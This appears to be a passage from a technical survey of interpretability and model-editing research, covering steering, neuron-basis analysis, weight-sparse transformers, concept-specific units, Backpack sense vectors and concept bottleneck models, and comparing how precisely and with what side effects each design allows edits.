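The edits usually gave a better trade-off than steering. On Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a steering vector that left other abilities at the same 76.0% raised refusal only to 85.4%. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the strongest steering result reached 79.4% refusal, with other abilities at 37.9%. But a gentler push gave 78.9% refusal and kept other abilities at 48.1%, so the last 18 points of refusal came with a drop of about 12 points in other abilities. On grade-school mathematics alone, the edited model fell from 48.3% to 26.9%.

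The larger Llama 2 lost more than the smaller one, but two models aren't enough to show a trend. Sun and colleagues also ranked settings by the target score, which favors strong edits over harmless ones.

After the edit, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 66.4% of harmless prompts that look risky, up from 60.1%, so it was not simply refusing everything. Steering that caused about as many of these mistaken refusals raised the refusal rate on the harmful requests to only 60.5%.

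Confining the edit to a few units usually helped. When Sun and colleagues spread the edit over all units, Llama 3 8B scored zero on the tests of other abilities. Gemma 2 2B, however, did slightly better on both truthfulness and other abilities with the spread-out edit. The useful units also differed with the behavior being edited. Refusal and truthfulness depended mostly on a few attention heads, while shortening a model's reasoning required changes to feed-forward neurons across many layers.

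### Are ordinary neurons good enough?

Several findings from 2026 suggest that researchers gave up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that tracing a model's computations through feed-forward neurons gives explanations as sparse as those from autoencoder features.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) makes the broadest case. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves in Qwen3-32B have one main job, and about another 7% have two related jobs. These estimates are preliminary and depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job.

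Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing to growth during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original letters. He also trained an improved version of an old image model at sizes spanning a factor of 300. The smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had a neuron for each kind. If language models behave the same way, larger ones should offer more precise places to edit. This is only a prediction, because his evidence covers what neurons respond to and how they connect, not the effects of editing them.

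In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model depends on its weakly active neurons. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each pass through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and the prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Different neurons are switched off for different inputs, so this doesn't mean that 92% of the neurons could be deleted.

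The number of neurons to keep track of still grows with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% increase in each of 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. From the smallest Gemma 3 to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

Anthropic's work shows most clearly why a neuron can be easy to read but hard to edit. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what each neuron adds to the residual stream. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

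But a neuron with one clear meaning can serve several unrelated facts. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct contributes "John" to the answer for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Switching it off to weaken one fact would also remove its contribution to the other. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of these represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can understand how the model recalls the fact and still have no single place to change it.

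Neurons look more useful for changing broad behavior. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, by the same researchers, reports that directions taken from neurons steer open models about as well as trained methods do. The method needs no labeled examples, but someone still has to choose the neuron. The *Neuron Persona Library* shows how few neurons suit a given purpose. It records Qwen3-8B's replies to "Who are you?" as each of the model's 442,368 feed-forward neurons was pushed up and down, one at a time. The model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI in only 3.9% of the replies, even though most of the pushes could be as large as the residual stream vector.

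### What a redesigned network has to beat

A purpose-built network should compete with the best editing methods for ordinary models, which are seldom the plain feature or the untuned steering vector. For broad tendencies, it has to beat prompting and targeted edits like those in *Steer2Edit*, with the same labeled examples available to both sides. The comparison should also include any capability lost in training. The refusal edit to Qwen2.5-VL 7B lowered scores on other abilities by 0.6 points. A purpose-built network that started more than 0.6 points behind the ordinary model would still score lower on those abilities, even if its edits had no side effects.

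Redesigning the network could improve the editing of individual facts much more, because ordinary models spread each fact over many shared neurons. A redesigned network would be clearly better if someone could change one fact by editing a few known parts, leave the model's other answers almost unchanged, and use the same edit on new questions without refitting it.

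## Training with most weights set to zero

An edit to one neuron can't affect another through a weight of exactly zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They wanted to make the models easier to understand, not easier to edit, and mostly measured how many connections a model needs for a given task. This is only an indirect measure of editability, because other tasks may use the same connections.

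### Keeping only the largest weights

The models resemble GPT-2, usually with 8 layers and a 2,048-dimensional residual stream, and learn to predict Python code. After every training step, the program keeps the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The next step still updates every weight, so a weight that was set to zero can become nonzero again. Suppose a matrix has the weights 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.05 and may keep two. The last two become zero. If the next update raises the third to 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged, the program keeps 0.9 and 0.5 and sets −0.4 to zero.

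Training starts with no limit on the number of nonzero weights, then lowers the number allowed steadily, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Gao and colleagues also impose mild activation sparsity by keeping only the largest quarter of the values at each point where a part of the network reads or writes. Some activation sparsity helped, but too much gave a worse trade-off between performance and circuit size.

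In an online comment, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says the main advantage of sparse weights is certainty that the model has no "interference weights", the small connections between unrelated features that come with superposition. Activation sparsity alone doesn't guarantee this.

### Isolating the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double closing quote. For each task, they searched for a circuit, the smallest part of the model that can still do the task. A circuit consists of nodes and the edges between them. Nodes are single neurons, single attention channels, and the points where a layer reads or writes one dimension of the residual stream. Edges are the nonzero weights that connect nodes.

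The search gives every node an adjustable number. If the number is positive, the node works normally. If it is negative, the search freezes the node at its average activation over the training text. The search then adjusts all these numbers to reduce

task loss + k · (number of nodes kept)

where k sets the price of keeping a node. An on/off switch has no slope for training to follow, so the search uses a smooth curve in its place when it computes updates. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86% every time.

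Averaged over the tasks, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model (one without the limit on weights) that predicted code equally well. Each circuit can do its task with the rest of the model frozen, but the search selects for that ability. Freezing only the circuit is a more informative test, and it made performance on the task collapse.

Measuring circuit size by counting edges favors sparse models, because they have fewer connections between the same number of nodes. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, counted nodes instead, using models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models still had smaller circuits than the dense model on two tasks. On a third, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

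Drori also found that the search can produce circuits the model doesn't use. A circuit of about 10 nodes was enough for the task of giving "he" or "she" after a name. Drori then tried a nonsensical task, giving "is" after male names and "when" after female ones, and the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. Freezing most of a network changes it drastically, and the search can choose what to freeze so that the rest happens to give the wanted answer.

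One node responded to female names in the pruned model but to male names in the full one, so an editor who trusted the circuit would misjudge the effect of changing that node. On another task, many of the 77 successful searches returned circuits that failed on prompts with two names of the same gender, although the full model got 81% of those prompts right. Drori attributes these problems to the search rather than to sparse training. Drori mostly set switched-off nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. Using zeros gave smaller but possibly less faithful circuits.

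### Closing a string

A Python string must close with the same kind of quote, single or double, that opened it. Gao and colleagues found a circuit for matching these quotes, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, and checked its parts by hand.

In the first layer, neuron 863 detects an opening double quote and neuron 2790 an opening single quote. Both write to the same two channels (single dimensions) of the residual stream. Channel 985 becomes positive for either quote, while channel 460 becomes positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses channel 985 to find the opening quote. It copies the value of channel 460 from there to the end of the string, where the sign determines which closing quote the model predicts. The nine edges are one into each neuron, two out of each neuron, one from channel 985 into the head's key, one from channel 460 into its value, and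 one out of the head.

An editor could make the model close every string with the wrong quote by reversing the sign of the weight from channel 460 into the head's value. The editor could instead change only strings that open with a double quote by reversing the sign of the weight from neuron 863 to channel 460, so that both kinds of quote push the channel down. Gao and colleagues don't report trying either edit.

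The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 edges, so 32 of them belong to something else. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined the other inputs to neuron 863. One matters mainly after a colon or at a double quote, as in the entries of a Python dictionary. Another seems to matter for the triple quotes around documentation, though its effect was too small to measure reliably. Reversing the neuron's output would therefore probably affect dictionaries as well as the function calls in the original task. The change to dictionaries would still concern double quotes, and whether it counts as a side effect depends on what the editor wanted.

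The head writes its result to channel 83. Over the whole training text, that output is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. After the first edit, any later part of the network that uses the channel to determine the quote type would also get the wrong value. Gao and colleagues chose this node as an especially clean example, and other nodes are less clean.

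Switching off the attention step in the string circuit raised the average loss over all the training text by about 0.00015 per token. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, removing one layer's contribution to the channel that tracks depth raised it by 0.004, about 27 times as much. These averages include both the intended change and any side effects, so they show only that some nodes are much safer to disturb than others.

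The string-closing circuit is the cleanest of the three that the researchers worked through by hand. The bracket circuit uses six channels with 283 edges to the rest of the network, and a circuit that tracks whether a variable is a set or a string uses seven channels with 100 such edges. Gao and colleagues could still use the bracket circuit to predict an error in the full, unpruned model. The circuit estimates depth by averaging over all the preceding text, so they expected a very long list to dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

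### What happens when one weight is deleted

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied what individual weights do across all text, not just in one task. They deleted one weight at a time, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python rule describing those tokens, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

To test a rule, they restored the deleted weight only on tokens where the rule held, then only on the other tokens. Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it where the rule holds brings the loss back to 2.001, the rule accounts for 90% of the increase. If restoring it on the other tokens brings the loss only to 2.009, 10% of the increase lies outside the rule. A rule passed if it accounted for at least 75% of the increase, left at most 25% outside, and held for no more than half of all tokens.

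| Model | Passed on one new sample of text | Passed reliably over ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. Among the weights that mattered most in the sparse models, about a quarter passed reliably. The true shares could be higher, because the rules can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person" or use context more than a few tokens away.

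This test comes close to measuring the side effects of an edit, since deleting a weight is an edit and, if a rule passes, nearly all the damage falls on the tokens it describes. For the weight tied to "import" and "from", essentially none fell elsewhere. But the language model writes each rule based on what the deletion changed. Someone editing the network starts with the change they want, and there may be no weight whose effects match it. The test also uses average loss, so improvements and damage on tokens outside the rule can cancel out.

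Single connections may still be better places to edit than whole neurons. One neuron in the sparse code model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights, with separate rules for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Switching off the neuron would affect all three kinds, while changing one input might affect only three-digit numbers. In an ordinary model, a neuron like the one for "John" has thousands of inputs, and an editor would rarely find a connection that affects only one of the neuron's uses.

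### Wider models and the price of zeros

Gao and colleagues trained models with between 0.9 and 14.8 million nonzero weights and varied the width separately. At a fixed width, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. When they widened the model and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the circuits got smaller and the model predicted code better.

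Doubling a network's width doubles the number of neurons and channels and quadruples the number of possible connections. If the number of nonzero weights stays the same, each neuron has half as many connections on average, and there are more possible places to put them. A wide, sparse network can therefore give a concept its own neuron where a narrow one would have to use the same neuron for several concepts.

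Training these models on more data lowered their prediction error but generally made their circuits larger, whereas making them wider improved capability while simplifying the circuits. I'd be wary of summarizing this as "interpretability improves with scale", particularly since the circuits all come from the same 20 easy tasks.

To know much more, a model also needs more nonzero weights, but Gao and colleagues could not keep models as interpretable beyond tens of millions of them. Even their 14.8 million is only about 1% of the number of weights in GPT-2 XL. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists this scaling problem as an open challenge.

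The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense ones, both to train and to run. Graphics processors get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. When the nonzero weights are scattered through a matrix, nearly every block contains mostly zeros, and the units multiply those as well. A program can skip the zeros, but it can't use the block units to do so. On Nvidia's H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Training takes more computation still, because the program must compute updates for all the weights set to zero to choose which ones to restore.

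Better software could recover some of this, and Gao and colleagues suggest several improvements. But they argue that even purpose-built chips couldn't make scattered weights as efficient as dense blocks, because the wiring to connect any input to any output takes up space. They conclude that training frontier models this way is infeasible, and hope instead to train research models as capable as GPT-3, which dates from 2020. Someone building an editable product this way would get a far less capable model than a dense one trained on the same budget.

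Other researchers have made only part of the network sparse. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) starts from a trained model and makes its attention connections orders of magnitude sparser. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many feed-forward neurons can be active at once, leaving the weights dense, and reports that a moderate increase in width can make up for extreme sparsity. Neither method removes unwanted connections throughout the network, as training with sparse weights does.

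### Steering a dense model through a sparse one

Because dense models need much less compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to control a dense one. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connected the two with a bridge before each attention and feed-forward layer. Each bridge has an encoder that turns the dense model's activations into sparse ones and a decoder that turns them back.

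Training penalizes errors in these translations. It also runs hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other, and penalizes differences between their predictions and the dense model's. The sparse model therefore has to compute something similar to the dense model at each layer, not just reach the same answers.

To steer the dense model, an experimenter picks one channel in the sparse model and compares its activation c on the real prompt with its activation c* on a prompt where the feature has the other value. The dense activations h then change to

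h′ = h + s·(c* − c)·r

where r is the direction the bridge assigns to that channel, rescaled to suit the dense model, and s runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full difference). This is ordinary steering with a vector that comes from a single, named part of a sparse circuit.

Both experiments used a four-layer dense model. In the first, the prompt contained a double-quoted string, and Gao and colleagues pushed the channel for quote type toward its single-quote value. The dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. In the second, the prompt ended in "return True", which should be followed by a new line. They pushed a channel that marks lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except" toward its value for "while True", which needs a colon. The colon became more likely, but the effect was weaker, and they describe the feature as only partially edited.

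The bridges carry some usable structure from one model to the other. But the experiments don't show that this works better than a difference-in-means vector computed from the same prompts in the dense model, which wouldn't require a sparse model. They also don't show how the pushes affected other predictions.

### Splitting dense weights into sparse parts

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, skip the sparse training. They take a weight matrix W from a finished dense model and approximate it as

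W ≈ AB

where A and B are both mostly zeros. Each column of A, together with the matching row of B, forms a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The method chooses A and B so that the layer's outputs on a small sample of text stay close to the originals.

Replacing a single matrix works on much larger models than sparse training does. Yan and colleagues replaced one feed-forward matrix in models of up to 27 billion parameters (Qwen3.5-27B). Their circuits needed fewer connections than those from transcoders, which are separate networks trained to imitate a feed-forward layer using sparse features. But the rest of the model stays dense, so these circuits describe only one step of a computation.

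The complete replacement covered all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small, which has about 124 million parameters. After some fine-tuning, the decomposed model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained sparse from the start with the same number of nonzero weights. Fitting and fine-tuning used less than 1% as much text as the sparse training, not counting GPT-2's original training text. Removing the circuits found in the decomposed model hurt performance on all four tasks tested, while removing those found in the sparse-trained model did little harm or even helped on two of them. But the sparse-trained model kept about a third of its weights and had no activation sparsity, so it is a weak proxy for models that keep 1 weight in 1,000.

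### Edits so far

No published study seems to have deliberately edited a weight-sparse language model and measured both the edit's success and its side effects. The string circuit would make a good first test. A researcher could reverse the weight into the head's value, check which closing quotes the model predicts in new code, and measure how much its predictions change outside strings. Attempting the same change in behavior in an equally good dense model, with the best available editing method, would show whether sparsity helped.

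The closest edit with measured side effects comes from Yan and colleagues, who made it to the original dense GPT-2 Small. On the prompt "The opposite of up is", they strengthened "down" relative to "left" by adding

α·(h·a)·d

to one layer's output. Here h is the layer's input, a is the input pattern of one unit from the decomposition, d is the direction that favors "down" over "left", and α sets the strength. This has the same form as a ROME edit, with the unit's pattern in place of one computed from the subject.

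At the strongest setting, the odds of "down" over "left" rose from about 26:1 to 32:1. The average KL divergence on seven unrelated prompts was 0.00004, equivalent to a shift of less than half a percentage point between two equally likely words. At comparable strengths, the edit had fewer side effects than either an edit through a randomly chosen unit or a small fine-tuning update.

But the model already answered "down", and reversing that preference would take a change about 15 times as large. Small divergences grow roughly with the square of the change, so the side effects might reach about 0.009, above the limit of 0.001 that Zhang set for sparse interventions. A simpler dense edit, which replaces *a* with the prompt's own activation, also gave a better trade-off than the sparse unit. Yan and colleagues call this edit an "oracle", but anyone who knows which prompt to change can compute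 that activation. The example was also chosen from eight candidates, partly because it suited the method.

Early editing experiments have also used other ways of splitting dense weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides the weights of a small, 67-million-parameter model into simpler components and includes hand edits to them. The online post *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* describes a hackathon project that used the same model and components. Fine-tuning gave better results when it was restricted to the one component whose description mentioned only German. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) proposes a useful check for such edits, which is to measure how much of the resulting change falls on the intended features and divide that by the figure for deleting random components. Without that comparison, a weak edit can look precise because it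 changes very little.

There is older evidence that sparsity itself helps with removal. *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (2023) pruned trained networks before making them forget some of their training data. Pruning brought the results of low-compute approximate methods closer to those of retraining without that data. The networks became sparse only after ordinary training, and forgetting particular examples is a different task from changing a chosen fact, but the experiments tested removal directly instead of counting the connections in a circuit.

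## Units and representations trained to carry one concept each

Sparse weights limit how many connections a neuron has, but they don't control what it represents. Other designs try to control that directly, either by changing the units or by building the model's predictions out of parts that each have their own meaning.

An early attempt, Softmax Linear Units (Elhage and colleagues, 2022), changed only the nonlinear function in the feed-forward layer. The new function multiplies each activation by its softmax share, and softmax gives most of the total to the largest activation. Activations of 4, 1, 1 and 1 become about 3.5, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04, so one strongly active neuron reduces the others to nearly zero. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) reports that this raised the share of neurons that people could interpret at first glance, with little loss in performance.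 But such changes can also hide features. When training penalizes mixing concepts in one part of a network, the mixing may move to another part.

### Units that compute "A and B"

Oskin replaces ordinary feed-forward neurons with units that combine two signals. From its input x, a layer computes two lists of numbers:

A = σ(Wₐx), B = σ(W_b x)

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so a value near 1 means that some property is present. Each pair of signals then produces two outputs:

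A·B ("A and B") and A·(1 − B) ("A and not B")

If A is 0.9 and B is 0.8, then A × B is 0.72 and A × (1 − B) is 0.18. An ordinary output matrix turns these products into the layer's contribution to the residual stream. Oskin uses the same form for the values that attention moves between positions. Training on next-word prediction determines what each signal detects, and nobody assigns the signals meanings.

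Training adds two penalties for each value v. The first is proportional to v and encourages sparse firing. The second pushes v toward 0 or 1, because a signal that stays around 0.5 is hard to read. It is proportional to v(1 − v), which is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1.

The second penalty can also make a signal useless. If m is the mean of v over many tokens and var is its variance, then

mean of v(1 − v) = m − (m² + var) = m(1 − m) − var

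The penalty is zero for a good detector that is 1 on a tenth of tokens and 0 elsewhere, because m(1 − m) and var are both 0.09. It is also zero for a signal that is always 0. Training often produces constant signals because they are easier to reach, and they tend to stay constant because σ is almost flat near 0 and 1, so the gradient there is small. When Oskin applied the penalty throughout the network, only 2% of feed-forward signals ended up both decisive and responsive to the input. Most of the rest were constants, and the model became much worse at predicting text.

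The repair is a variance floor, an extra penalty for each signal that is proportional to

max(0, 1 − var/0.003)

It is zero for any signal that varies enough and largest for a constant signal. With the floor in place, the share of decisive and responsive feed-forward signals rose from 2% to 25%, and perplexity (a measure of prediction error) fell from 23.2 to 20.1.

The variance floor might interfere with representing rare concepts. A signal fully on for 1% of tokens has a variance of 0.0099, well above the floor, but one on for fewer than about 1 token in 330 falls below it. Most people and places are mentioned far less often than that. A combined output can be rarer than its parts. If two independent signals are each on for 2% of tokens, "A and B" is on for only 1 in 2,500. Oskin doesn't test whether the network stores rare facts this way.

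Layers became unstable late in training when more than about half of their units were of this kind, so in the final design each unit learns its own blend of the new operation and an ordinary neuron. No unit became fully ordinary, but only about a fifth used the new operation almost exclusively. In this model, 78% of feed-forward signals and 50% of attention signals were decisive and responsive. It predicted text about as well as an ordinary transformer of the same size, but both had only 125 million parameters. Oskin also trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences between versions may be due to chance.

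### Editing one unit at a time

To test edits, Oskin picks a unit and a word, and adds a multiple of the word's output vector to the unit's output weights, so that the word becomes more likely whenever the unit fires. Oskin adjusts the multiple for each unit so that every edit has the same intended effect, then measures side effects as the KL divergence between the old and new predictions at tokens where the unit does not fire.

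| Layers | How many times smaller the off-target change was than in an ordinary transformer |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 1.4 |
| 3–5 | 2.9 |
| 6–8 | 184 |
| 9–11 | 52 |

Early layers showed little advantage because their combined outputs rarely fired. Three of the first five layers had no unit that Oskin could edit in this way.

The large figures for the deeper layers follow partly from the design. An edit to a unit's output weights has an effect in proportion to the unit's activation. Where the activation is exactly zero, the edit can affect a token only if attention carries in the change from another token. An ordinary neuron usually has a small nonzero activation even when it is "off", so an edit to it usually has some effect there too. The new units confine an edit to fewer tokens but don't make it much smaller overall. When Oskin counted all tokens, including those where the unit fired, the average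 change was 0.019 for the new units and 0.026 for ordinary neurons.

The side effects that matter most to an editor may also occur where the unit fires. If a unit for Seattle also fires on the aquarium, this test doesn't count a changed answer there as a side effect. Oskin didn't replace any facts or test paraphrases or neighboring facts. He compared the new units with single ordinary neurons, but not with an editing method such as ROME.

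Among 294 units in the new model, those that fired more decisively leaked less, with a rank correlation of −0.56. Units whose values were near 0 or 1 on at least 90% of tokens had a median off-target change about 370 times smaller than units whose values were near 0 or 1 on less than half of tokens. Depth may explain part of this difference, since the indecisive units were mostly in the earliest layers. Units that fired on more tokens leaked more.

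Units whose outputs corresponded to a recognizable group of words tended to leak more (a correlation of +0.48). This is consistent with the weak link between interpretability and steering in sparse autoencoders. Someone looking for a safe place to edit should therefore check when a unit fires before checking what its output means.

Promoting a word by adding its output vector late in the network is also a crude edit. Oskin compared it with adding a difference-in-means direction at a middle layer, using two concepts, France and the ocean. The comparison measured how far the model's output was from what it produces when the text really does mention the concept. For France, the KL divergence from that reference was 0.77 with no edit and 0.45 with the difference-in-means direction. Promoting the word raised it to between 13 and 30, because the model repeated the word without behaving as if France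 were the subject.

### Joining two concepts and separating many

A unit with two inputs also allows an edit that depends on two concepts at once. In one layer 6 unit, Oskin replaced the weights behind A with a difference-in-means direction for "king" and those behind B with one for "France". The "A and B" output then reached 0.35 in texts that mentioned both and was exactly zero in texts that mentioned only one or neither.

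Oskin says that an ordinary neuron can't detect when two concepts are both present because it only adds its inputs. That seems too strong. If each concept contributes 1 and the neuron has an offset of −1, it receives 1 when both are present and 0 or less otherwise. But a "king" signal of 2 could then activate it without France. Signals that can't exceed 1 avoid this problem, and the editor has no offset to tune. The experiment shows that the detector works, but it doesn't measure how the detector affects what the model writes or what the model loses from the unit's original function.

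Having readable units also didn't mean that each concept had its own unit. Removing any single "A and B" unit barely changed the model's predictions, but removing all of them caused a large increase in loss, 0.65 nats. In the first layer, the network computed a handful of operations, with roughly 180 copies of each. In the deep layers, it spread abstract concepts over 15 to 40 units, and no single unit could reproduce them.

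Oskin's remedy is a decorrelation penalty, which increases the training loss when two signals tend to rise and fall together. It therefore penalizes both copies of the same detector and signals that many computations share. With the strongest penalty, the average correlation between signals fell from 0.51 to 0.016. The average number of later units that used each concept fell from about 21 to 1.4. Before the penalty, about 1,200 units used the most widely shared concept. The number of inputs needed to describe a unit rose from about 2 to 15, because each unit had to compute its concept from scratch.

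This made editing much easier. In the original model, changing a concept meant editing a median of 562 units that fired together, and the side effects grew with the strength of the edit. In the decorrelated model, it took editing only one unit, and the off-target change stayed at around 0.0001 at every strength. Prediction quality didn't get worse, but the share of decisive and responsive signals fell from 78% to 62%.

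Oskin expects losing shared parts to hurt performance on new combinations of familiar concepts, which the quality tests don't cover. It could also make edits less complete. If several computations share one representation of the Space Needle's location, a single edit can update the city, the country and the travel directions together, but an editor may have to find and change every copy if each computation has its own.

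### Predictions built from word senses

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, leave the hidden units alone and restrict how the model forms its output. A Backpack model gives every word in its vocabulary 16 sense vectors, which stay the same in every context. To predict the next word after position i, it computes

oᵢ = Σ α·C(word)

where C(word) stands for a sense vector, the sum runs over all the senses of all the words so far, and each α is a weight of zero or more. An ordinary transformer reads the whole text and chooses the weights. The output matrix then turns oᵢ into a score for each possible next word, so anyone can see which words a given sense makes more likely. One sense of "science" favors "fiction" and "denial", while another favors "replication" and "citation".

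Hewitt and colleagues replaced the part of each "MacBook" sense vector that pointed toward "Apple" with a matching amount of "HP". The model then continued a sentence about the MacBook with "HP has continued with its Linux-based computing strategy". They show only a few such samples and don't measure side effects.

They did measure a related edit, which reduced gender stereotyping of job titles such as "nurse" and "CEO". The tenth sense of these words carried most of the stereotype. In a small set of test sentences, the more likely of "he" and "she" was on average 4.3 times as likely as the other. Removing the tenth sense from the job title cut this ratio to 2.9, and choosing how much to remove for each job cut it to 2.2. For an ordinary transformer, the ratio started at 7.0, and removing a gender direction from its word vectors lowered it only to 6.7.

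The largest Backpack has 170 million parameters, of which 124 million belong to the transformer that chooses the weights. It predicts web text as well as an ordinary transformer with 124 million parameters, so the editable senses add about 37% to the parameter count. It scored higher than the ordinary transformer on a test of long-range context (37.5% against 34.9%) but lower on grammar (76.3% against 81.9%).

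Because senses belong to words, this design suits "MacBook" better than "Space Needle". A new sense for "Needle" would also be available in texts about sewing, where only the context weights could suppress it.

Hewitt and some of the same colleagues later automated the choice of senses. Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, give the model one simple sentence per change, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis". They find about ten sense vectors, out of some 800,000, that matter more for that sentence than for ordinary text, and train only those. Then they test the model on more natural paragraphs. An edited model counts only if its loss on general text stays within a set limit, which makes this a fairer test than most. With the limit at 0.001%, the 170-million-parameter Backpack changed as follows:

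| Goal | Success before | Fine-tuning all weights | LoRA (a restricted form of fine-tuning) | Fine-tuning a few senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a country's capital | 9.9% | +2.0 | +1.7 | +2.6 |
| Name a company's chief executive | 3.1% | +0.2 | −0.2 | +1.6 |
| Avoid a stereotype | 76.3% | 0.0 | 0.0 | +1.9 |
| Balance "he" and "she" | 9.2% | −0.5 | −0.8 | +12.0 |
| Conjugate rare verbs | 56.4% | 0.0 | 0.0 | +10.6 |
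| Recall facts about newly prominent subjects | 23.0% | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |

Most of the advantage comes from pronouns and verbs, and the gains on facts are tiny. On texts where the edit should not apply, editing the senses did more damage than the other methods under looser limits, but almost none under this stricter one.

Hewitt and colleagues also transferred the changes to a larger model. They ran the small Backpack before and after the edit and added the difference in its predictions to those of GPT-J, which is 35 times as large. At the strictest limit, this raised GPT-J's average success by 4.1 points, compared with 1.0 for LoRA applied directly to GPT-J. At the 0.1% limit, both kinds of direct fine-tuning did better than the transfer. The researchers conclude that developers could design one model for capability and another for editability.

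For facts, an ordinary editing method may still be better. At a limit of 0.01%, MEMIT raised Pythia 6.9B's success on capitals by 21 points when the researchers marked which words named the subject. The transfer from the Backpack raised GPT-J's success by 6.4 points at the same limit. The models differ and MEMIT had extra information, but someone changing a known fact can usually supply it.

### Representations made of discrete codes

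*Codebook Features* (2023) goes further and removes continuous values from parts of the network. After a feed-forward layer or inside an attention head, the model compares the activation vector with a fixed list of code vectors, called the codebook, and replaces it with the sum of the few closest codes. The residual stream stays continuous, which helps training. Each code is either on or off, so an editor has no strength to tune. To push the model toward a topic, the editor finds codes that are active in text about it and switches them on while the model writes.

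The experiments used language models with up to 410 million parameters, and the codes modestly reduced prediction quality. Using the codes to change a text's topic shows that they affect the output, but it doesn't measure what else changes. Discrete codes also don't guarantee one concept per code, because a concept can depend on a combination of codes that the model also uses for other purposes.

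### Named concepts in an 8-billion-parameter model

In the designs described so far, someone has to work out what each part means after training. A concept bottleneck instead names parts of the network in advance and trains them to match labeled examples. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) adds a layer of these named neurons just before the output, and a final set of weights connects each concept to the words that express it. To steer the model, an experimenter sets one neuron, such as "sport", to a high value. The tests check whether the text becomes about sport and whether another language model rates it as fluent, but not whether other behavior changes. *Concept Layers* (2025) criticizes the design for being specific to one task and for relying on an outside model to supply the concepts.

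The company Guide Labs has used this idea at a much larger scale. Its announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), presents an 8-billion-parameter model in which explicit control of concepts is meant to replace thousands of safety training examples. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens a block at a time instead of writing one word after another. Its technical report, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, gives the representation that reaches the output as

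h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is a weighted sum of vectors for more than 33,000 named concepts, and û is a weighted sum of vectors for about three times as many concepts that the model learned without labels. The residual ε is the transformer's output h minus k̂ and û. In the final model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at a time. Word scores depend linearly on h̄, so each concept's contribution to any word's score can be computed exactly.

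To steer toward a concept, the experimenter adds the concept's vector to the activations at many layers of the transformer. This is ordinary steering with a vector that comes with the model. At first it didn't work well. Guide Labs tried it on 72 concepts and had a language model rate each text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality:

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
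|---|---|---|---|
| After main training, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After main training, prompting | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After main training, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

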